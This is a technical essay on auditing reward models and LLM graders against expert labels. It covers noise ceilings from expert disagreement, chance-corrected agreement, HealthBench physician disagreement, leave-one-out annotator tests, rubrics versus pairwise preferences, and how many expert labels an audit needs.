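An auditor usually knows only D, the average of d over all the items, but the ceiling also depends on how the disagreement is distributed. If every item is equally contentious, each has d = D and the ceiling is (1 + √(1 − 2D)) / 2. Suppose instead that experts are unanimous on some items and evenly divided on the rest. An evenly divided item has d = 0.5, so these items make up a share 2D of the total. The best scorer matches an expert on half of them and on all the others, so the ceiling is 1 − D. Every other distribution gives a ceiling between these two values, because m is a concave function of d.

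HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, comes with a large set of labels of this kind. Physicians read a chatbot's answer and decided whether it met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items. Some items had more than two physicians and so more chances of a split, and the rate for a random pair of physicians is about 22%. With D = 0.22, the two extremes look like this:

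| | Disagreement spread evenly | Disagreement only on coin-flip items |
|---|---|---|
| How experts divide | 87 to 13 on every item | Unanimous on 56% of items, 50 to 50 on 44% |
| Best agreement with one expert | 87% | 78% |
| Best agreement with a majority of three | 96% | 78% |
| Items on which four experts split two to two | 7.3% | 16.5% |

Recruiting more experts raises the maximum score only when experts disagree because of occasional slips. In that case, a majority of three gives the more popular label about 96% of the time, because two experts rarely slip on the same item. If each expert is equally likely to choose either label, so is a majority of three.

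An auditor can distinguish the two cases by counting two-to-two splits among four experts, but not by counting splits among three, which occur on 1.5 × D of the items (33% here) in both cases. Because 94.1% of the HealthBench items have labels from exactly two physicians, counting splits can't show where the ceiling lies between 78% and 87%.

The same formulas work for pairwise preferences. Any two of the physicians who relabelled pairs for Lyu and colleagues disagreed about 30% of the time, so a reward model's highest possible agreement with one of them is between 70% and 82%. A model at 65% would have 5 to 17 points to gain, much less than the 35 points between its score and 100%.

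The highest score a reward model can reach is at least 1 − D, the rate at which experts agree with each other. People sometimes treat this rate as the maximum, but a scorer that always gives the more popular label can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

### Correcting for chance

On HealthBench, 77% of the labels are "met", so a program that always answered "met" would agree with a physician 77% of the time, one percentage point less than a second physician would.

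Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula as

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall proportions of each label but assigned the labels at random. Two physicians who each label 77% of items "met" would agree by chance on 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%. Their observed agreement of 78% gives a kappa of (0.78 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.38. For the program that always answers "met", p_o and p_e are both 0.77, so its kappa is 0.

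HealthBench itself uses a different measure, macro F1. For each label, F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the items to which both the scorer and the physician give that label, FP those to which only the scorer does, and FN those to which only the physician does. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Both labels count equally however rare one of them is, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) points out, makes macro F1 less sensitive to unbalanced labels than raw agreement.

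Suppose two physicians grade 100 items. They both say "met" on 66, both say "not met" on 12, and disagree on 22, with 11 in each direction. F1 is then 0.86 (132/154) for "met" and 0.52 (24/46) for "not met".

| Scorer | Agreement with a physician, % | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 77 | 0 | 0.44 |
| A second physician | 78 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Kappa can also differ when agreement rates are similar, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, slightly less than in the original, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about 50%, so the "met" and "not met" labels must have been more evenly balanced than in the original.

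For pairwise preferences in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A reward model with 62% agreement therefore has a kappa of 0.24. Correcting for chance lowers the score but doesn't change which model ranks first.

Norman and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. On RewardBench, the judges matched the labels 83% to 96% of the time, with kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. The gap between agreement and kappa was much larger on MT-Bench, where a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but they estimate chance agreement at one third, which would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% excludes comparisons that people had called ties. The kappa seems to include them, and if so, they probably account for most of the difference.

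### Where HealthBench's disagreement comes from

The data that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment says whether one answer met one of 34 criteria. To find out what makes the labels vary, they fitted a statistical model that adds up a few effects:

label = average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect, which measures leniency, accounts for 2.4% of the variance. A typical physician's rate of "met" labels is only about 7 points from the average. Differences in strictness hardly matter here, although they were large among the three psychiatrists on some scales. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 points.

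The criterion effect accounts for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. A criterion that nearly every answer meets can have a large effect without causing any disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

The residual, which covers everything else, is 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas found that medical specialty, the benchmark's own category labels, the wording of the criteria and numerical representations of the text didn't explain much of it. They conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", but a large residual can't support a conclusion that strong.

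First, the residual includes more than disagreement. The model has no term for the individual answer, so when both physicians say that one answer met a criterion and another didn't, that difference goes into the residual. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how large this part is. For binary labels, the variance within an item is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. That 61% includes the 2.4% from leniency, so disagreement makes up about 59 of the residual's 82 points. The other 23 or so are differences between answers that physicians agree about.

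Second, some of the disagreement may come from physicians who would grade the same item differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists agreed with their own earlier readings on only 53% of the cases with atypia, a borderline abnormality. They suggest that this inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of HealthBench's residual, but no physician graded the same item twice, so this is a guess. If it's right, averaging over more physicians or asking each one again would remove much of that inconsistency.

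Third, "unexplained" only means the variables the researchers tried didn't explain it. For example, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the kinds of question the physician had graded, and they acknowledge that this may have been too crude to detect an effect.

#### Missing information and uncertain medicine

Whether a conversation involved uncertainty, and of what kind, did make a clear difference. A separate group of physicians had recorded this for part of the benchmark. Some uncertainty was reducible, because the user had left out relevant information or written something ambiguous. In other conversations, the only uncertainty was irreducible, because the medicine is unsettled.

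| Uncertainty in the conversation | Items | Physicians disagreed, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0 |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55, while irreducible uncertainty left them almost unchanged (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). The physicians were grading answers, and those who know that the evidence is unclear can easily agree that an answer should say so. But when the uncertainty is reducible, for example because the user hasn't mentioned her age or her other medicines, each physician may imagine a different patient and grade the answer for that patient.

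Physicians disagreed on about 19% of these items. If the items with reducible uncertainty had the same disagreement rate as the others, the total would fall to about 13%, a reduction of almost a third. Borgohain and Mariathas call the practical effect modest because the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates the effect. The estimated reduction assumes that missing information causes the extra disagreement, which the data don't prove, since conversations with missing information may also have had harder criteria.

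On the same assumption, the ceiling in medicine varies with how often physicians disagree. With 28% disagreement, the best possible agreement with one physician is between 72% and 83%, and with 13.4% it is between 87% and 93%. An auditor can't raise the ceiling just by dropping incomplete questions, because real users will keep asking them. The auditor would do better to tell the experts what to assume about the patient, or whether a good answer should first ask for the missing details.

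### Why matching the experts' agreement rate isn't enough

If the ceiling is uncertain, an auditor might instead use the experts' agreement with each other as the target. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does the Citation Matter?*, where they wanted to use GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at a macro F1 of 0.707, and physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. On 52 English cases in *JHealthBench-L*, however, automated graders agreed with physicians less than physicians agreed with each other, scoring between 0.667 and 0.674 compared with 0.728.

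Even a scorer that clearly passes this test may not be a safe substitute for a physician. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a correct label, and each physician gets a random 13% of them wrong, so that two physicians disagree on about 22%. A scorer labels 900 answers correctly but approves the other 100, all of which wrongly omit a drug interaction. It agrees with a physician on 87% of the 900 and 13% of the 100, or about 80% overall, while two physicians agree on about 78%.

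The scorer also makes fewer errors than a physician, 100 compared with about 130. But all 100 are the same error, and a policy trained on the scorer's verdicts may learn to leave interactions out.

Breaking the results down by topic would expose this scorer, since its agreement on drug interactions is 13%. The auditor can also look at the items on which three physicians unanimously reject the scorer's label. If the physicians err independently, all three will be wrong on only about 0.2% of items, so the scorer would be wrong on nearly all the items they reject. This inference is weaker when the audit includes items that split physicians evenly, because all three will reject the scorer's label on one in eight of those by chance. Rejections clustered on one topic are stronger evidence of scorer error than the same number scattered across the audit.

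Checking that a scorer repeats its verdicts doesn't help either. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small language model, was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same pairs of answers again, with a reliability of 0.992. But it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, when 50% would be fair.

### Leaving one expert out

If an auditor compares a reward model with the majority vote of three physicians, the panel members' own scores overstate how well a physician would do on the same test, because each member's vote helps decide the majority. When pairs of physicians disagree on 22% of items, the panel splits on 33% and each member is outvoted on a third of those, so a member matches the majority on 89% of items on average. An equally good fourth physician would match it on only 78% to 84%. A reward model as good as a physician would therefore score 5 to 11 percentage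 points below the panel members.

Leave-one-out comparison removes this advantage by comparing each expert in turn, and the scorer, with the remaining experts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a version of this method. Three senior physicians graded answers about 53 diseases, and the researchers compared each physician's grades with the shared judgment of the other two, with a fourth physician deciding when those two disagreed. The researchers considered their automated grader acceptable if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition makes a mediocre grader easier to accept when the sample is small, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

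Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned leave-one-out comparison into a formal test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. The same steps work for a reward model if the auditor treats the answer it scores higher as its vote:

1. Remove one expert. For each item, count how many of the remaining experts agree with the removed expert and how many agree with the model.
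2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the removed expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε. If it is, the model beats that expert.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

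The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most.

Suppose that, on 100 pairs, the model ties with the removed physician on 80, does better on 5 and does worse on 15. The model's share is then 85% and the physician's is 95%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's share must be significantly above 75%, and it is (p is about 0.01). If the results are the same for the other two physicians, the model passes, even though it did worse than each of them three times as often as it did better. With an allowance of 0.1, the model fails because its share would have to be significantly above 85%.

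A large allowance for experts makes sense when the goal is to save money on labels. An auditor should set it close to zero, because the audit is looking for errors that only experts catch. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the researcher can justify them, and they list the consequences of mistakes as one possible reason.

With three experts and two possible labels, the model and the expert it is compared with tie whenever the other two experts disagree, because any vote matches exactly one of them. Those pairs can't distinguish the model from the expert. For physicians like those in Lyu and colleagues' study, such ties would occur on about 30% of pairs, so an auditor may need more than 100 pairs.

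#### What a pass can hide

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models from 2024 and earlier. On images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all the annotators overall. But when the researchers tested each feature separately, the models passed on color and did poorly on shape, including asymmetry and irregular borders, a systematic weakness that the overall pass did not show.

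Annotators gave 89% of the summaries in one dataset the top score for factual consistency. Mistral-7B, a small model whose scores across the dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, did best on this quality because it also gave the top score most of the time. This is the same problem as with the program that always answers "met", and Calderon and colleagues propose giving the rarer labels more weight.

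The test also requires the same annotators to label many of the same items, which large datasets often can't provide. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures the change in the panel's agreement (Krippendorff's alpha). By default, the model passes if it is unlikely to increase disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement with the model on the panel may fall to 0.34.

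With their default prompt, language models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. One image dataset had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked. There, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test is unreliable when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend agreement of at least 0.2. HealthBench's physicians meet that threshold, but most of its items have only two labels and the test needs three.

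Both tests compare the model with a pool of people the researcher chooses, so the model passes more easily if the pool is weak. In MultiPref, one of the datasets Omar and colleagues used, replacing one annotator's label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33. But half of those labels come from crowdworkers, and the models in Jha's study agreed with crowdworkers more than with the experts. The higher agreement is therefore weak evidence that Gemini judges like an expert.

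Calderon and colleagues also describe a version for a researcher with only one expert, which compares how often the model and a non-expert agree with that expert. This suits a reward model trained on non-expert labels, because it shows whether the model has become better than the people who labelled its training data. It can't show that the model is good enough, since those people may have been very poor judges.

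Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels like these, a model that reproduces the majority vote gets the highest possible score, even with a strong panel. Leaving one expert out therefore doesn't fix the main weakness of a panel audit, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the human annotators.

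## Expert rubrics compared with expert pairwise preferences

HealthBench's physicians marked one answer at a time against written criteria, while the physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study picked the better of two answers. An auditor can use either method, and the choice can change the audit's conclusion about a reward model.

### One pair of answers judged both ways

In an invented example, a client wants to buy all the shares of a software company and asks a chatbot whether the company's largest customer contract will survive the sale. Under the contract, a change of control counts as an assignment, which needs the customer's consent. A customer who hasn't consented can terminate within 60 days. Answer A explains all of this accurately but advises the client to buy the shares first and ask for consent afterwards. Answer B leaves out some details but advises getting consent before the purchase.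 The reward model scores A at 1.1 and B at 0.6.

A lawyer giving a pairwise preference reads answers A and B and picks B, because the client could lose the contract by following A. The reward model scores A higher, so the audit records a disagreement.

A lawyer using a rubric grades each answer separately:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the sale counts as an assignment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
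| Says that the customer may terminate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the 60-day period | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Quotes the definition of a change of control | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Misstates the contract (each time) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 |

A now ranks higher, so the audit records an agreement. The auditor can use only the order of the rubric totals, since a 4-point lead has no fixed equivalent in the reward model's scores.

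This rubric's writer didn't foresee an answer that gets the contract right but the advice wrong. Adding a criterion worth 5 points for advice to get consent first would put B ahead by 11 to 10, but at 3 points A would still lead by 10 to 9. The pairwise preference reflected the bad advice without anyone having to foresee it. But it records only "B", so the auditor can't tell whether the lawyer objected to the advice or just liked the shorter answer.

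### How HealthBench's rubrics work

According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. An answer gains points for desirable behaviors and loses points for undesirable ones. GPT-4.1 judges which criteria the answer meets, and the points are added up and normalized. There is no minimum, so an answer can make up for a missing warning with points from other criteria.

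Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but some "consensus" criteria, such as referring emergencies promptly, are shared across conversations. Physicians agreed that these behaviors matter, but they often disagree on whether a particular answer meets the criteria (the disagreement rate is 22.5%).

### Fifty-one lawyers use both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared expert rubrics with expert pairwise preferences on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that former large-firm lawyers wrote for the legal AI company Harvey. Each task came with an expert-written rubric with 2 to 26 criteria.

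The researchers needed answers whose order of quality didn't depend on either method. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers, each time setting six qualities to the same level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. As a check, they had GPT-5.4 compare the answers. It preferred excellent answers to good ones 69% of the time, and good to intermediate 67% of the time. Some other ways of varying quality produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted to avoid making the comparisons too easy.

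The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level and either graded all three with the rubric or compared each pair without allowing ties. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. Their time was worth an estimated $48,500.

| Measure | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
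| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median minutes per judgment | 1.92 | 4.73 |

The win rate is how often a lawyer preferred the answer with the higher intended quality or, with a rubric, gave it more points, counting a rubric tie as half a win. Preferences did better than rubrics on both correlation and win rate, probably not by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.494 to 1.021 for the correlation and 0.067 to 0.186 for the win rate.

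The time saved in an audit could be larger or smaller than these medians suggest. Judging one pair takes one comparison or two rubric gradings, which is about 2 minutes against 9.5. However, the lawyers had already read all three answers by their third comparison, so a lawyer who sees only one pair would probably need more than 2 minutes. The time saved also shrinks as the number of answers to each question grows, if every pair is compared. Six answers need 6 gradings or 15 comparisons, which at these medians is nearly 29 minutes either way. These times exclude writing the rubric.

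### Why one gap is six times the other

Expert preferences lead expert rubrics by 0.758 on rank correlation but only 0.127 on win rate, partly because the two metrics use different scales. Random judgments would average 0 on correlation and 0.5 on win rate. Rescaling win rates to run from −1 to 1, as correlations do, changes the preferences' win rate from 0.669 to 0.338 and the rubrics' from 0.542 to 0.084, which doubles the gap to 0.254.

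The rest comes from pooling. The win rate averages individual judgments, but for the correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the judgments on a task, using a Bradley-Terry model for preferences and average scores for rubrics. They then compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 otherwise.

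Each pairing in a task received about 17 preferences. If each lawyer independently picks the better answer 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each lawyer is right 54.2% of the time. The pooled results are similar. Preferences put two levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels compared, and rubrics did so on 53% to 60%. Adding more graders won't correct a rubric that typically scores the levels in the wrong order.

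The win rate is the better guide for most audits, because few auditors can afford 17 experts per pair. A majority of three such lawyers would pick the better answer about 74% of the time if their errors were independent. The 0.908 figure is more relevant for ranking models over many judgments.

### How much of the advantage is length?

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the answer with the higher intended quality was also the longer one, so a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have appeared almost perfectly accurate.

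Yang and colleagues tested this by having 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent answer and regenerated its weaker rival to be longer than it, by about as many words as the rival had previously been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They then split the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before = 0.5 + Q + L
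after = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = (0.703 − 0.437) / 2 = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 0.203 advantage over chance.

The calculation assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. But the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis, so some of L may reflect better content rather than a bias towards length. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 57% for the share that remains after accounting for length.

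If the assumption holds, lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57% of the time when length is balanced. That is not much better than the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different samples, and longer answers may also have earned more rubric points. I therefore think the speed advantage is better established than the accuracy advantage.

The results by experience raise another doubt about the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience preferred the higher-quality answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with twenty years or more. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. But senior lawyers may also value something the prompts didn't vary, such as brevity, which an auditor would want to identify.

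Another drawback of prompting for quality is that all six qualities rise and fall together. Real answers are often strong in one respect and weak in another, like the two in the invented example. When the researchers generated answers with mixed strengths and weaknesses, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (0.58 against 0.45), but no lawyers judged these answers.

### Why the rubrics did so poorly

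On about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, answers of different quality received the same points. The remaining quarter also did little to distinguish better answers from worse ones. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer received more points on 14.1% of the comparisons and fewer on 10.5%.

One explanation is that the rubrics didn't measure what the prompts varied. In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. An answer with deeper analysis scores no higher on such criteria than a shallower one that covers the same points. Different rubrics might have done better, so the study is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

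GPT-5.4's rubric scores favored the better answer only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. From intermediate to excellent answers, the average points earned rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the average deductions rose more, from 1.9 to 3.0. Longer answers may give a grader more to penalize. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent answer above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%, while the lawyers' scores changed little. All eight language models tested did better with comparisons than with rubrics.

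### The evidence for rubrics

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, report much better results for RubricsTree, a system for grading personal health advice. It has over 100 yes-or-no criteria arranged in a tree. A language model selects the branches relevant to a question, and an LLM judge checks the answer against each criterion in those branches.

RubricsTree agreed more closely with a panel of six experts than did an LLM judge that scores answers holistically against general principles. Its ICC was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for the holistic judge, and its kappa was 0.787, compared with 0.431. When the researchers gave the health assistant false data about a user, such as made-up blood-pressure readings, RubricsTree lowered the assistant's score in at least 97% of cases, while the holistic judge did so in 49% to 58%.

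Nobody in the study compared two answers, so this isn't evidence that rubrics beat pairwise preferences. Only one of the six experts was a physician. The kappa measures agreement on individual criteria, so it may show that people and models apply the criteria the same way without showing that the total scores favor the answers experts would choose.

The weights are a reason for caution because each branch of the tree divides its weight equally among the branches or criteria below it. If two branches each have half the weight, and one contains five criteria and the other two, each criterion counts for 10% in the first branch and 25% in the second. A criterion about emergency care could therefore count for less than one about tone just because its branch contains more criteria.

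*ClinConsensus* has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria that physicians wrote for that case. Two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers from 11 models, and their agreement (macro F1) ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Physicians' agreement on HealthBench was lower, at 0.681, so specific criteria may be easier to apply consistently, though the cases and answers also differed.

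Graders can apply a rubric consistently even if its criteria don't reflect what makes an answer good. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, other physicians found that those answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. The 11 models met between 40% and 52% over the full benchmark, even though GPT-5.1, a stricter grader, scored them. The models may have given better answers, or the rubrics may reward thoroughness that physicians consider unnecessary. A rubric audit would count a reward model as correct for preferring the longer chatbot answer, and only having physicians compare the answers directly could show whether they agree.

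An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit in the benchmark's main score, a threshold taken from the physicians' average. This suits judging whether an answer covers enough, but it would work poorly for comparing pairs, because an answer that meets nine criteria would tie with one that meets none.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) provides the third piece of evidence, which comes from training. It has a language model write a rubric from a reference answer, sorting criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls, and uses the resulting scores as the reward. Yang and colleagues say that policies trained this way outperform those trained on an LLM judge's direct ratings in medicine and science. Those ratings were again of single answers, not pairwise preferences. Yang and colleagues also question whether rubrics written from reference answers would work as well in law,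 where experts may dispute the reference answer.

### What each method can diagnose

A rubric can help a developer find out what a reward model has learned. Suppose only one answer in each of 200 pairs of legal answers gives the correct deadline, and the reward model prefers that answer in 110 pairs (55%). In another 200 pairs, only one answer in each pair has clear headings, and the model prefers it in 170 (85%). The model seems to respond much more to clear headings than to correct deadlines. The answers will differ in other ways too, so the auditor should check whether the pattern holds among pairs that score the same on the remaining criteria.

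In *ClinConsensus*, breaking scores down by type of criterion revealed a gap that pairwise preferences alone could not have shown. Averaged over the 11 models, answers met 60.2% of the generic criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the case.

Pairwise preferences are better for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. They can also expose faults in the rubric. If lawyers keep choosing the answer with the lower rubric score, a criterion is probably missing or has the wrong weight, unless the lawyers are responding to something irrelevant like length.

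### Combining them

The simplest way to combine rubrics with pairwise preferences is to show experts the rubric while they compare two answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking answers. It reports that on US law exams, a pairwise judge given the rubric matched ordinary rubric grading. Nobody has yet tested comparisons where the judge gives a reason for each criterion, which would keep some of the rubric's diagnostic detail.

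Another approach uses preferences to test a rubric. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) did this with 2,000 pairs of search result sets that people had compared. A reward model agreed with their choices on 68.7% of pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Dropping the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 percentage points, while giving all the criteria equal weight lowered it by only 0.3. Judging search results is very different from judging legal advice, but an auditor could run the same test with lawyers' preferences to find out which parts of a rubric matter.

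Such a test needs a rule for small differences in rubric totals, since a lead of 10 to 9 may mean nothing. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) treats a pair as a tie if the scores are close enough, and sets the threshold so that ties are as common in the scores as in the human judgments.

In the contract example, an auditor could have one lawyer choose between A and B without seeing the rubric and give a one-sentence reason. A second lawyer would then grade both answers with the rubric, because someone who has just chosen B may judge it more generously on every criterion. Researchers have found this halo effect in essay marking. The first lawyer prefers B, the second lawyer's rubric scores favor A, and the first lawyer's reason points to the missing criterion about consent. The auditor can add that criterion but should test the new rubric on fresh pairs, since it is easy to keep adding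 criteria until a rubric reproduces any set of choices.

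## How to audit with few expert labels

Having a second lawyer grade each pair, or testing a revised rubric on fresh pairs, takes more expert time, which can easily be the largest cost of an audit. Yang and colleagues valued an hour at $1,000 for lawyers from large firms and $125 for those recruited through a data company. They used those rates to calculate the $48,500 estimate for their study, although some of the lawyers worked for free.

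If three lawyers each judged 400 pairs at the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes per preference, the work would take 38.4 hours and cost $4,800 to $38,400. The real total would probably be higher, because total time depends on the mean, and a few slow judgments raise the mean without changing the median. If every judgment in the study had taken the median time for its method, the total would have been about 170 hours. The recorded total was 242 hours, even though the researchers excluded 56 records longer than 30 minutes. At the same ratio, the 400 pairs would take about 55 hours and cost $6,800 to $55,000.

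Three legal experts each scored 50 instances for *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, for about $221 in total, or roughly $1.50 per expert per instance. That is much less than one rubric score in Yang and colleagues' study, which would cost nearly $10 at the lower rate and the median time. The lower price saves money only if the expert still has time to verify the answer.

### How many pairs to label

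If a reward model agrees with the experts on 75% of 200 randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 6 points. Halving the margin to 3 points takes four times as many pairs.

With a fixed number of labels, the auditor can have one expert judge each pair or have several experts judge fewer pairs. Suppose each of n pairs gets k labels. The variance of the measured agreement is then

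(variance between pairs + variance within pairs / k) / n

The variance between pairs comes from the reward model being right more often on some pairs than on others. The variance within pairs comes from experts disagreeing about the same pair, and for two possible choices it is half their disagreement rate. Extra experts reduce only the second part, but extra pairs reduce both. For a model with 75% agreement, the margins are:

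| How the auditor uses 600 labels | Margin if experts disagree on 30% of pairs | Margin if they disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 pairs, one expert each | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 300 pairs, two experts each | 3.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 200 pairs, three experts each | 4.1 points | 5.4 points |

Having a second expert label the same item wastes the most labels when experts usually agree, because the second label then mostly repeats the first. In real annotation data, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

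Whether to label more items or collect more labels per item depends on what the auditor measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. Adding items helped most when the metric counted wins, while adding ratings per item helped most when the metric was mean absolute error. With mean absolute error, even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each to show a significant difference. An audit that counts agreements on pairs is closer to counting wins. If the reward model had to predict what share of doctors would prefer an answer, the auditor would need many doctors per pair to measure that share.

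With only one expert label per pair, an auditor can measure how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen expert, but not how often it would match a majority of three. The auditor also can't measure how often experts disagree, which is needed to estimate the noise ceiling. Yang and colleagues had this problem because they generated 50 versions of each answer. Among their 1,530 preferences, different lawyers judged the same pair in only three cases.

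An auditor with 600 labels could therefore have one expert judge each of 400 pairs and four experts judge each of another 50, chosen at random. In the example with 30% disagreement, this raises the margin of error for average agreement only from 3.5 to 3.9 points, and the auditor also learns the experts' disagreement rate to within about 8 points. With only 50 such pairs, the auditor can't reliably tell whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated on coin-flip pairs. The experts would split two to two on about 7 pairs if it is spread evenly and about 11 if it is concentrated, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

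### Comparing two reward models

A developer choosing between two reward models needs to estimate the difference between their rates of agreement with experts. This takes fewer expert labels if both models score the same pairs.

Suppose model X matches the experts on 78% of 400 pairs and model Y on 72%, and the two models choose different answers on 56 pairs. The expert must agree with exactly one model on each of those 56, so X matches the expert on 40 and Y on 16. The other 344 pairs don't affect the difference. The margin of error for the 6-point gap is 3.6 points, which makes X's lead fairly convincing. Testing each model on its own 400 pairs would have required twice as many expert labels and given a wider margin of 6 points.

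The auditor can go further and send the experts only pairs on which X and Y disagree. Finding 400 of these would take about 2,860 unlabelled pairs, which both models can score with little compute. The margin of error for the gap then shrinks to about 1.4 points. However, the experts would no longer see pairs that both models get wrong, so the auditor can learn which model is better but not whether it is good enough to use.

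### Pairs that share a prompt or an expert

These margins assume that the pairs are independent. Four pairs of answers to the same question aren't, because a reward model that doesn't know about lithium may get all four wrong. If m judgments in a group have an average correlation of c, the number of independent judgments they are worth is

m / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

With four pairs per question and a correlation of 0.3, 400 pairs from 100 questions are worth about 211 independent ones.

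Judgments are also grouped by expert, because each expert has stable preferences that may be closer to or further from the model's. If ten experts judge 40 pairs each, a correlation of just 0.05 between judgments by the same expert means the 400 judgments carry only as much information as about 136 independent ones. With 40 experts judging ten pairs each, that rises to about 276. A correlation of 0.05 isn't extreme, since for a model with 75% agreement it means that experts' individual agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 10 points.

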